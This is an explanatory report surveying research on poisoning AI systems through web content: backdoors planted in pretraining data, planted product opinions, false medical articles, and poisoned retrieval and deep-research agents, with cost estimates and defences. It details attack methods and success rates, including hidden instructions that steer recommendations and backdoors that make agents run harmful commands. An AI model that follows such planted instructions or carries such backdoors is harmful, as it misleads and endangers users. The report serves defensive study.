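The most direct defence is comment-aware extraction, in which the developer removes comments or filters them separately from the rest of the page. Most of the software needed for this already exists. Resiliparse, the extractor used in the simulation, has an option that controls whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura, a popular alternative, includes comments by default but lets users exclude them.

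Stripping comments also removes some useful text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages by format and predicted which mixture would work best for a broad test of knowledge. That mixture gave extra weight to question-and-answer forums. The paper also put comment sections and discussion forums in one category because its models could not reliably tell them apart. A developer who strips comments carelessly could easily lose forum answers too.

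Provenance-aware filtering, which would give less weight to pages where anyone can post, whether or not anyone has abused them, looks like a better tradeoff. If 23% of comment pages have open forms, they make up about 0.8% of the crawl, so a developer could discard them all without losing much. Attackers would then have to register accounts, which would raise the price of each comment.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive captures of a page and flagging new user text. Developers would have to store and process old captures, and most flags would probably be false alarms because honest readers add comments too.

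Searching for the poison itself is harder. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that filters need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, because so few are enough for an attack to work. A filter that caught 90% of planted comments would raise the number needed from 6,300 to 63,000, which would cost $630 at a cent each.

Current detectors don't seem to come close to catching 90% of planted text when it looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested detectors on a set of mathematics problems for tuning a model, with 100 planted examples hidden among 5,040 honest ones. Most of the detectors found none of the 100, and the best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding every planted example with no false alarms. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports more success with images and captions by looking for patterns that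 many poisoned examples share, although the method also removes some harmless data. Neither test used web comments, but a filter has even less evidence to work with when it sees one short comment inside a long page.

Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or moderating comments. They would have to do the work and would lose some conversation, while much of the benefit would go to AI developers and their users. Owners have their own reasons to fight spam, but these are weakest on old or abandoned blogs, where a stray comment bothers nobody. Stricter default settings in WordPress, which runs on 85% of the pages with comments, could protect many of those sites without any work by their owners.

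## Training experiments: how many planted documents change a model

The estimates for planted comments assumed that 250 documents in the training data are enough to change a model. That number comes from an experiment with a very simple backdoor. The evidence that a few hundred documents can change how favorably a model describes a product is much weaker.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether the number of planted documents matters, rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had usually described attacks by that percentage. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions.

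The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

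Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train a model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. A website owner might want such a backdoor because putting the trigger on their own pages would stop AI systems from using those pages.

The team tested the attack by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

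The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size.

A second set of tests used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The team suspects that the model needs a certain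 number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

The number of poisoned examples needed is sometimes much higher than 250. In one version of the German test, the team fed Pythia batches of only poisoned examples, starting from three different points in its training. Each time, the backdoor worked after four batches, or about 4,100 examples, regardless of how much clean text the model had already trained on.

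### What later training does to a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also continued training poisoned copies of Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The team could not explain this pattern.

They then poisoned the tuning stage, which an attacker could reach only by getting into a developer's smaller and more closely guarded datasets. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the German backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, again across a hundredfold range of clean data. When all the poisoned examples came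 first, however, training Llama on enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Tuning aimed at the planted behaviour worked even faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

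The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives tuning, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The best evidence on whether such a backdoor survives comes from an older paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and then tuned them as assistants. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the tuned models wrote gibberish after the trigger up to 100% of the time. The backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%.

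At those percentages, the successful attack used about a million tokens and the failed one about 100,000. Souly's attack failed with 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000, so the two studies agree reasonably well on how much text a gibberish backdoor needs. All the models in the older study were trained on the same amount of text, so it could not separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their percentage.

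### Constant number or fixed percentage

Training datasets keep growing, which raises the cost of an attack proportionally if it needs a fixed percentage of the documents but not if it needs a constant number.

The table below compares the smallest of Souly's standard training sets with the 5.5 trillion tokens used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. It uses the earlier estimate that about 4% of planted comments reach the training data. At the invented price of one cent per comment, each document that gets in costs about 25 cents. The table also assumes that documents average 1,680 tokens, as Souly's did.

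| What the attack needs | Small corpus (12 billion tokens) | Large corpus (5.5 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 250 documents, $63 | 250 documents, $63 |
| 0.0035% of the tokens | 250 documents, $63 | 115,000 documents, $29,000 |
| 0.1% of the tokens | 7,100 documents, $1,800 | 3.3 million documents, $820,000 |

If an attack needs the same number of planted documents whatever the model's size, larger models are better targets. They take no more documents to poison, and they may well have more users, which raises the benefit to the attacker. Developers also can't protect themselves by adding clean text. If the attack instead needs a fixed percentage of the training data, adding clean text forces the attacker to plant more documents. At 0.1%, the attacker would have to post about 80 million comments without anyone noticing.

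The top right cell is an extrapolation. Olmo 3's training set is 21 times larger than the largest set Souly's team tested. Olmo 3 was also trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 40 for Souly's models. This much clean text per parameter might dilute the poison more.

Document length could also raise the attacker's cost. The test comments behind the 4% estimate averaged only about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of documents, matching 250 of Souly's documents would take about 8,400 comments. Getting that many through would mean posting 210,000, which would cost $2,100 instead of $63. Souly's team did not test how document length affects the result.

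For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the percentage does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted. They measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, so higher numbers mean worse predictions, and found that it roughly follows

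Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the amount of poison stays the same while the dataset grows, ε shrinks and so does the damage.

The exponent a determines how quickly the increase in error shrinks as ε gets smaller. Standard theory predicts a = 2. Training on clean data brings a model to a smooth minimum of error, where the slope is zero, so a shift in the model proportional to ε raises the error in proportion to ε². The measured exponent was not a whole number, and both C and a changed with the model's size and how long it had trained.

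Halder and colleagues reproduced fractional exponents in a simplified regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A parameter q describes how quickly such examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33. Ten times as much clean data would then cut the damage to about a quarter in the first case and about a twentieth in the second, so a saboteur would have to add more poison to do the same damage.

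### Changing what a model tells everyone

Souly's trigger phrase was rare, so almost nothing in the training data contradicted the poison. A planted opinion about Boeing competes with all the other training text about Boeing, so I expect it to be harder to plant, and that seems to be true after tuning.

 

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to test belief manipulation in pretraining. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons for which they always promoted the wrong answer. They poisoned the training data with dialogues favouring the chosen side, then tested the models on held-out questions. After tuning, the poisoned models were consistently more likely than clean ones to favour that side. One 7-billion-parameter model generated a reply to a user that described Texas as slightly smaller than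 California.

That attack used 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. The researchers tried lower rates only with the gibberish backdoor, so the 0.001% result does not apply to beliefs.

Graf and colleagues tested lower rates on smaller models. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. For each of three rivalries (Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, Pfizer and Moderna), they took 40 short passages that favoured one company and repeated them to fill the chosen share of the data. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the passages did so a little over 50% of the time.

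The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. Base models have finished pretraining but not tuning.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.1% poison | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
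| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the amount of poison again seems to matter more than the percentage. Graf's team also tested a rate of 0.01%, which is about 260,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model. For the 709-million-parameter model, a rate of 0.001% is a similar amount, about 280,000 tokens. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points and the larger one by 11.1, even though the larger one was trained on 11 times as much text. With ten times as much poison, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Another comparison fits this pattern less well, because 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points and the largest model by only 11.2.

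Tuning removes most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test comparisons per rivalry, even the 2 or 3 points that remained after tuning could be partly noise. The planted passages looked like chat transcripts, which a developer could easily filter out. When the team removed the labels that marked who was speaking, the shift in the largest tuned model disappeared (−0.3 points).

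These results make belief manipulation look like a poor investment. For the largest model, 0.001% of the data is about 520,000 tokens, or 10,400 comments of average length. An attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments, costing $2,600, for a shift of 2.3 points after tuning. Spending $260,000, a hundred times as much, would raise the shift to 2.6 points.

The boot seller's training attack looked profitable when 1,000 documents cost $250 and changed 4% of answers. If placement costs $2,600 and only 2.3% of answers change, the attack costs $12,600 in total and brings in about $8,400. Most of these figures are still invented, but the estimated profit clearly depended on the assumption that planted opinions survive tuning.

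It is unclear whether tuning would remove as much from a large commercial model. The trend in Graf's models suggests it might remove more, but the planted beliefs in the older study persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after a second round of tuning on comparisons of better and worse answers. The two teams used different tuning data and test questions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

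### False medical articles

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) tested a more harmful kind of false belief. Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice. The articles averaged 600 tokens each and cost less than $100 in total. The researchers then trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on data that included some of these articles.

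The lowest dose was one million tokens of vaccine misinformation out of 100 billion, or 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this dose, 2,000 articles, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. At the team's stated price, the articles cost less than $4 to write.

The size of that effect is unclear. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained false information at this dose. The poison caused about two thirds of those answers if 4.8% means percentage points, but about one in twenty if it means a relative increase.

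The researchers tested the models by having them continue short phrases about medical topics, but people don't use a tuned assistant that way. Given how much tuning weakened the planted opinions in Graf's models, an assistant built from these models might well produce less of the false material.

Alber and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to TechSpot, they estimated that the attack would take 40,000 articles and still cost under $100. This assumes that planted articles must make up a fixed percentage of the training data, so 20 times as much data requires 20 times as many articles. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of articles, 2,000 would be enough.

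Writing the articles is cheap in both cases, and the main expense is getting them into the training data. At 25 cents for each document that gets in, 2,000 articles would cost $500 and 40,000 would cost $10,000, which a company or a state could still afford.

A developer might not notice the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recounts that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language tests. The team's proposed defence compares medical claims in the model's output with a database of accepted relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. The defence doesn't require anyone to find the poison in the training data. It does need a reliable database, which exists for medicine but not for opinions about hiking boots.

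### Whether 250 documents can make a model say anything

Later accounts often state Souly's result more broadly than the experiment supports. Zhang and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that poisoning depends on the absolute number of samples, that 250 documents are enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that the International AI Safety Report highlights the finding. Their summary leaves out what the backdoor did, so a reader could easily conclude that 250 documents can make any model say anything.

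Souly's team showed that 250 documents can teach a model of up to 13 billion parameters, before fine-tuning, to write gibberish after a particular phrase. Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. The team leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

Hu and colleagues have since tested a harder goal, which took more planted documents. The goal was a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then tuned them on clean data. Each model got 32 tries at every test request, and the attack counted as successful if the model issued the command at least once.

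With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was ordinary text that a user might supply, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. When the team tried smaller doses with the rare string, success in the run used for comparison fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which is ten times as many as Souly used. The low figures come from single training runs and are noisy. For example, a dose 20 times larger than 2,500 documents gave only 0.8%.

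A 1.4% success rate would be useless to someone who wants to change public opinion, but it may be enough for a criminal, who needs only one of many agents to run the command. At 25 cents per document, 2,500 documents cost about $625, which is little compared with what a criminal could steal from one compromised machine.

In this experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary-text trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf's team found the opposite after tuning. This may be because tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which could correct a planted opinion, but almost nothing like the backdoor's trigger.

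A trigger can also be subtler than a fixed phrase. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) used African American Vernacular English as the trigger for toxic replies. Poisoning about 40 of 4,000 tuning examples made a 1-billion-parameter model markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect, and the effect was stronger in a 3-billion-parameter model. This attack requires access to the tuning data, so someone who can only post on the web could not easily carry it out.

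Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating evidence for one part of an attack as evidence for the whole, and the warning applies to these experiments. Souly's team tested the largest models but not realistic tuning. Graf's team measured what gets through the filters but trained only small models. Hu's team tested a damaging behaviour but placed the poison directly in the data.

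None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect those larger models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but checking that would take a far larger training budget. AI developers could test it more cheaply, since they already pay for such training runs. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data at several rates and check which still work in the finished model.

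## Laboratory tests of retrieval: how few documents change an answer

Planting an opinion through training data took hundreds or thousands of documents, and tuning removed most of the effect. Far fewer documents can be enough when the model retrieves them, because it reads them just before it writes the answer. In laboratory tests, five short texts usually changed the answer to a question, and sometimes one did.

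Most of these tests use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works like AI search but looks up passages in a stored collection instead of on the web.

### Being retrieved and being believed

A planted text changes an answer only if the search retrieves it and the model then uses its claim in the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed the attack in *PoisonedRAG* to meet both conditions and tested it on 100 factual questions. For each question, they generated five short texts supporting a wrong answer and added them to a collection of 2,681,468 passages, mostly from Wikipedia. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Before the attack, it had answered 70% correctly.

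Cruder attacks were weaker at either getting retrieved or changing the answer. Texts that only repeated the question came up in every search but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. Persuasive texts written without regard to the search made up 48% of the retrieved passages and produced the wrong answer on 69% of the questions.

The 97% success rate comes from a setup that favours the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question and the team planted five, so planted texts made up about 96% of what the model read, leaving almost no correct evidence. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more passages or the team planted fewer. The test also used models from 2023, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

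### Competing text matters more than collection size

Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as many as before, and the attack still worked on 95% of the same questions. This makes sense, because the millions of passages about other subjects do not rank high enough to be retrieved.

Correct passages about the same question do compete with planted ones. In Zou and colleagues' tests, when planted texts were a minority of the five passages the model read, the attack failed on some questions, probably because the model could still answer them from the other passages. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on standard question sets and on expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but much less well on the expanded ones.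 Since extra passages about other subjects made little difference to PoisonedRAG, the added text probably weakened the attacks because it was relevant to the same questions.

The best targets are therefore data voids, queries for which little or no reliable content exists. Five planted texts might well determine a system's answers about a company founded last month, but they would probably have little effect on its answer to a question that hundreds of good pages cover.

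*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG on 500 questions with a small model from Meta. The attack succeeded 72.6% of the time, well below the original result of 97%. The studies used different models and questions, so the gap does not show that the original result was wrong, but 97% looks like the top of the range.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. In Yang and colleagues' basic system, it succeeded 85.8% of the time, more often than PoisonedRAG. The basic system lacked a component that many commercial systems include, and adding it almost entirely stopped the attack.

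### Getting a product recommended

A seller usually wants a recommendation rather than a false answer to a factual question. The early studies of this problem tested how a page's content affects the way an AI system treats the page after receiving it.

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They edited pages in ways an honest publisher might, such as adding statistics, sources or quotations. They then measured how much of the answer drew on each page, giving more weight to text near the top of the answer. On Perplexity, a public AI search service, adding quotations improved this score by 22%. Stuffing pages with keywords, an old trick for search engines, worked poorly.

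Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested dishonest methods in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They published a website with 50 pages about fictional products and news outlets, some containing hidden instructions to the AI system, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search it. Hidden instructions raised Bing's recommendation rate for the fictional cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from brands such as Nikon. In some tests with four competing products, attacks placed on a product's own page succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

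Attacks from a separate page worked much less often on Bing, at most 25% of the time, though they were more successful on Perplexity. The team also found that each seller gained by attacking, regardless of what the others did, but all of them lost recommendations when everyone attacked.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues used real product pages from 50 categories, with eight products in each. They used software to search for hidden text that would raise the product a model ranked lowest. On average, the attack closed between 54% and 96% of the gap to first place, depending on the model. GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (83% against 58%), so a more capable model was not necessarily safer.

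Results from later tests differ on how much honest-looking edits achieve. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most such methods largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the material the model reads worked significantly better, and the gains shrank as more sellers adopted the same methods.

Kong, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, got a much stronger result from ChatGPT. They rewrote pages for 80 fictional brands using five methods, and the pages rewritten with one method, CORE, came first 82.5% of the time. That rate was 73.8% with the candidate addresses in one fixed order and 93.8% with the order reversed.

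The two results may be compatible. CORE could be better than the older methods, and ChatGPT had no prior knowledge of the fictional brands. Pfrommer and colleagues found that brand and model names strongly influenced some models' rankings, so an established competitor would probably be harder to beat.

### Systems that search several times

Deep-research agents split a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report with citations. More searching should make a single planted page less influential. When Zou and colleagues tried their attack on a simple agent that chose its own searches, the success rate fell from above 90% to between 52% and 72%.

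A single page can still be enough to change an answer. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SafeSearch, a test that inserted one unreliable website into real search results across 300 cases. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, and misinformation that was hard to verify was the most dangerous. The survey also reports that newer agents often reduce the influence of a single page by checking other sources, but that attacks work much better when a planted entry appears in the results of every search.

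Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, which searched through Google. For each topic, they chose a user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, that the agent often retrieved. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the page's search excerpt, without changing anything on the live web.

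| Agent | Runs in which the page came up | Reports naming the product, if the page came up | All reports naming the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The test still assumed that moderators would leave the text up and that Google would choose it for the excerpt. In a version that dropped the assumption about Google, the team put longer texts at the end of full Reddit threads, using up to three pages per topic. Between 18% and 31% of reports then named the product.

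Results also depended on the subject. On 460 varied questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports recommended a compound that does not exist. Exposure also differs between commercial products. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, though citations do not include everything a system read.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, measured how far a planted story spreads through a report. They planted five coordinated documents for each of 25 questions given to an agent running GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. When the documents competed with web results, 26.4% of the claims in the agent's reports matched the planted ones, with broad or causal claims weighted more heavily than simple facts. The share ranged from 14.2% for comparisons of methods to 35.1% for forecasts, where there is less firm evidence to contradict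 a false story.

### Getting into the collection

Most of these designs skip a step that a real attacker would have to get through. The full chance of changing an answer is

P(changed) = P(placed) × P(retrieved) × P(believed)

where each chance applies only if the text cleared the step before. Zou and colleagues put their texts directly into the collection, so P(placed) was 1. Nestaas and colleagues told the AI systems which website to search, and Pfrommer and colleagues supplied the pages or their addresses, so P(retrieved) was close to 1 too. Pan and colleagues' planted documents had to outrank real pages, but their software added them to the candidates for every search.

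*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research on GEO keeps the candidate documents fixed, to separate the effect of the wording from changes in the search results. This is sensible for comparing two versions of a page, but it does not measure how often a new page would reach a reader.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) handles the problem better by recording both how many pages the attacker planted and what the model saw. Some planted pages never appear in search results, and others appear without the passage that matters.

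The missing step can change the result greatly. As an invented example, suppose that half of all planted texts stay online and that half of those the model reads change its answer. An attacker would then change 15% of answers by planting text on a page that comes up in 60% of searches, but only 0.25% by planting it on a new website that comes up in 1% of searches. Only experiments on the live web can supply real numbers.

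In a private collection, such as a company's internal documents, the main obstacle is getting write access. An outsider might need a stolen password, an accomplice on the staff, or a form that feeds customers' text into the system. Once inside, a planted document may face very little competition. In Pan and colleagues' tests, two or three documents had a large effect when the attacker controlled the document store, but the attack on web results built up more slowly. The 97% from *PoisonedRAG* is therefore more informative about a private collection that someone has already broken into than about the web.

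Anyone can publish on the open web, but places in the search results are scarce. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses spend more than $80 billion a year on conventional search engine optimization. Popular pages with user comments are attractive to attackers, who can add text to a page that already appears in the results.

A collection built from a Wikipedia snapshot falls between the two. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but by the earlier estimate only 6.5% of malicious edits get into a snapshot, so getting five texts in would take about 77 edits per question. Bans would probably stop anyone who tried this for many questions.

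### What it costs to target a thousand questions

An attacker using retrieval pays for each question. If M is the number of questions and k is the number of texts each one needs, the cost formula becomes

C = F + M·(k/q)·u + expected penalty

A larger collection raises the cost only if it contains more good text about the targeted questions, which would raise k or lower the chance of success. Generating the texts adds little to the cost, since Zou and colleagues needed only about two GPT-4 requests per text.

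The table uses the boot seller's invented figures: a fixed cost of $200, a 50% chance of getting each text in, $10 per attempt and a penalty of $10,000. The seller's 1% chance of getting caught over ten attempts works out to about 0.1% per attempt. If the risk is independent for each attempt, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to get caught.

| Texts needed | Cost for 1 question | Cost for 1,000 questions |
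|---|---|---|
| Five per question | $400 | $110,200 |
| One per question | $240 | $28,900 |
| One for every 16 related questions | $240 | $2,650 |

With five texts per question, the fixed cost soon becomes negligible and the total grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. Attacking retrieval has no equivalent to attacking training, where one success can affect every user of a model. It is therefore cheap for a seller with one product but expensive for someone who wants to change answers on every subject.

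The last row shows how the cost falls when questions overlap. Zhang and colleagues' 176 questions averaged 16 per topic, and one page served each topic. This changed fewer answers than writing five texts for each question would, but at a success rate of 30%, the attacker pays about $9 per question changed, compared with about $114 for five texts per question at 97%.

When Zou and colleagues paraphrased their questions, the texts written for the original wording still worked 87% of the time. An attacker therefore pays roughly per topic rather than per wording, and the cost of reaching a large audience depends on how many different topics people ask about.

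### Defences inside the retrieval system

The cheapest defence that worked well was a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the passages by relevance. Yang and colleagues tuned one on ordinary text, with no examples of attacks. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8% and that of the one-text attack from 85.8% to 3.0%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 33.4% to 37.4%.

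At those rates, each changed answer would cost an attacker about twice as much with PoisonedRAG and nearly 29 times as much with the one-text attack. The reranker did less against plain disinformation that was not written to match the search, whose success rate fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%. It seems to filter out awkward text better than false text. Yang and colleagues also designed an attack that worked well against rerankers, even with a single document, so the protection may not last.

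| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question (Zou and colleagues) | Success fell from 97% to 87% | Extra model calls for each question |
| Add a tuned reranker (Yang and colleagues) | Success fell from 72.6% to 34.8% | Another model to tune and run; accuracy rose |
| Block user-written sites (Zhang and colleagues) | Removes planted comments on blocked sites | Sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 |
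| Keep follow-up searches tied to the original question (Pan and colleagues) | Planted share of the report fell from 38.5% to 18.3% | Little extra work; usefulness score rose from 0.50 to 0.62 |

Blocking user-written sites lowered the reports' average quality score, the usual measure, only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that this score mostly reflects how well the model writes. It could easily miss the loss of first-hand advice about cancelling a contract or choosing a restaurant. Blocking also does nothing about planted text on sites that are not on the blocklist.

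A developer could instead have a model check each retrieved text for manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking every text would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and checking only user-written pages would increase it by 7% to 11%. They did not test how many planted texts such a check would catch.

Filters that look for unnatural writing are cheaper but worked badly. Zou and colleagues could not catch most planted texts this way without also rejecting many honest ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the planted text was more fluent than real user comments, so such a filter would tend to remove the real comments first.

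Another approach gives the retrieved pages to several separate model runs and combines their answers, which limits how much any one page can influence the result. Nestaas and colleagues think this could work for simple facts, where most sources should agree. They doubt it would work for recommendations, such as which camera to buy, because there is no single correct answer for honest pages to agree on.

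## Experiments on the live web

The laboratory tests mostly skipped a real attacker's first step, getting a page into the search results. In 2025 and 2026, a few research teams and individuals tried the whole process by publishing false but harmless pages on the real web and later questioning commercial AI systems. Many of the pages turned up in answers within days, and some cost nothing to publish. But nearly all of them described made-up things, so no other page contradicted them.

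### Which sites AI search cites, and who can post there

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions in English and Chinese to ten AI-search platforms: ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services. They collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Some platforms mostly cited a small number of sites. On Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, 20 sites received 70.8% of the citations, compared with 20.5% on DeepSeek. Baidu's own sites made up 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms.

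Grok cited about 52 pages per question and supplied 36% of all citations, so a site that looks popular in the totals may be cited mainly by Grok.

On average, 8.2 of the ten sites each platform cited most accepted posts from ordinary users. To test how hard posting was, the team picked 22 publishing sites that the platforms cited often or widely, then tried to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen of the sites had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

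Reddit ranked first among the sources of both Google AI and Grok, but it was one of the harder sites to post on. Opening an account took only an email address, but new users had to earn a reputation score before they could post freely, and moderators deleted many posts. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required at least 1,000 followers. An attacker can get around such rules by buying an account or slowly building one up, which raises the fixed cost, F, rather than the cost of each post.

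### An invented concept, a real debate and a keyboard

In April the team published articles about three subjects on nine of these sites, 27 articles in all. The subjects were an invented engineering method called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. Every article contained made-up names and figures that appeared nowhere else, so the team could recognise them in an answer. The team then asked each platform five questions a day about each subject for a week.

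Eight of the ten platforms cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. Only three cited the articles about programmers, and three cited those about the keyboard.

Liu and colleagues calculate most of their rates from the day a platform first cited a post. This reasonably separates slow indexing from a low tendency to cite the posts, but it leaves out platforms that never cited one. The last two columns of the table show rates for the same counts over the whole week, assuming each subject accounted for a third of the 1,004 answers.

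| Subject | Cited a post, after first citation | Repeated a planted detail, after first citation | Cited a post, all answers | Repeated a planted detail, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% | about 39% | about 20% |
| Real debate | 18.8% | 3.5% | about 5% | about 1% |
| Invented keyboard | 36.4% | 4.7% | about 9% | about 1% |

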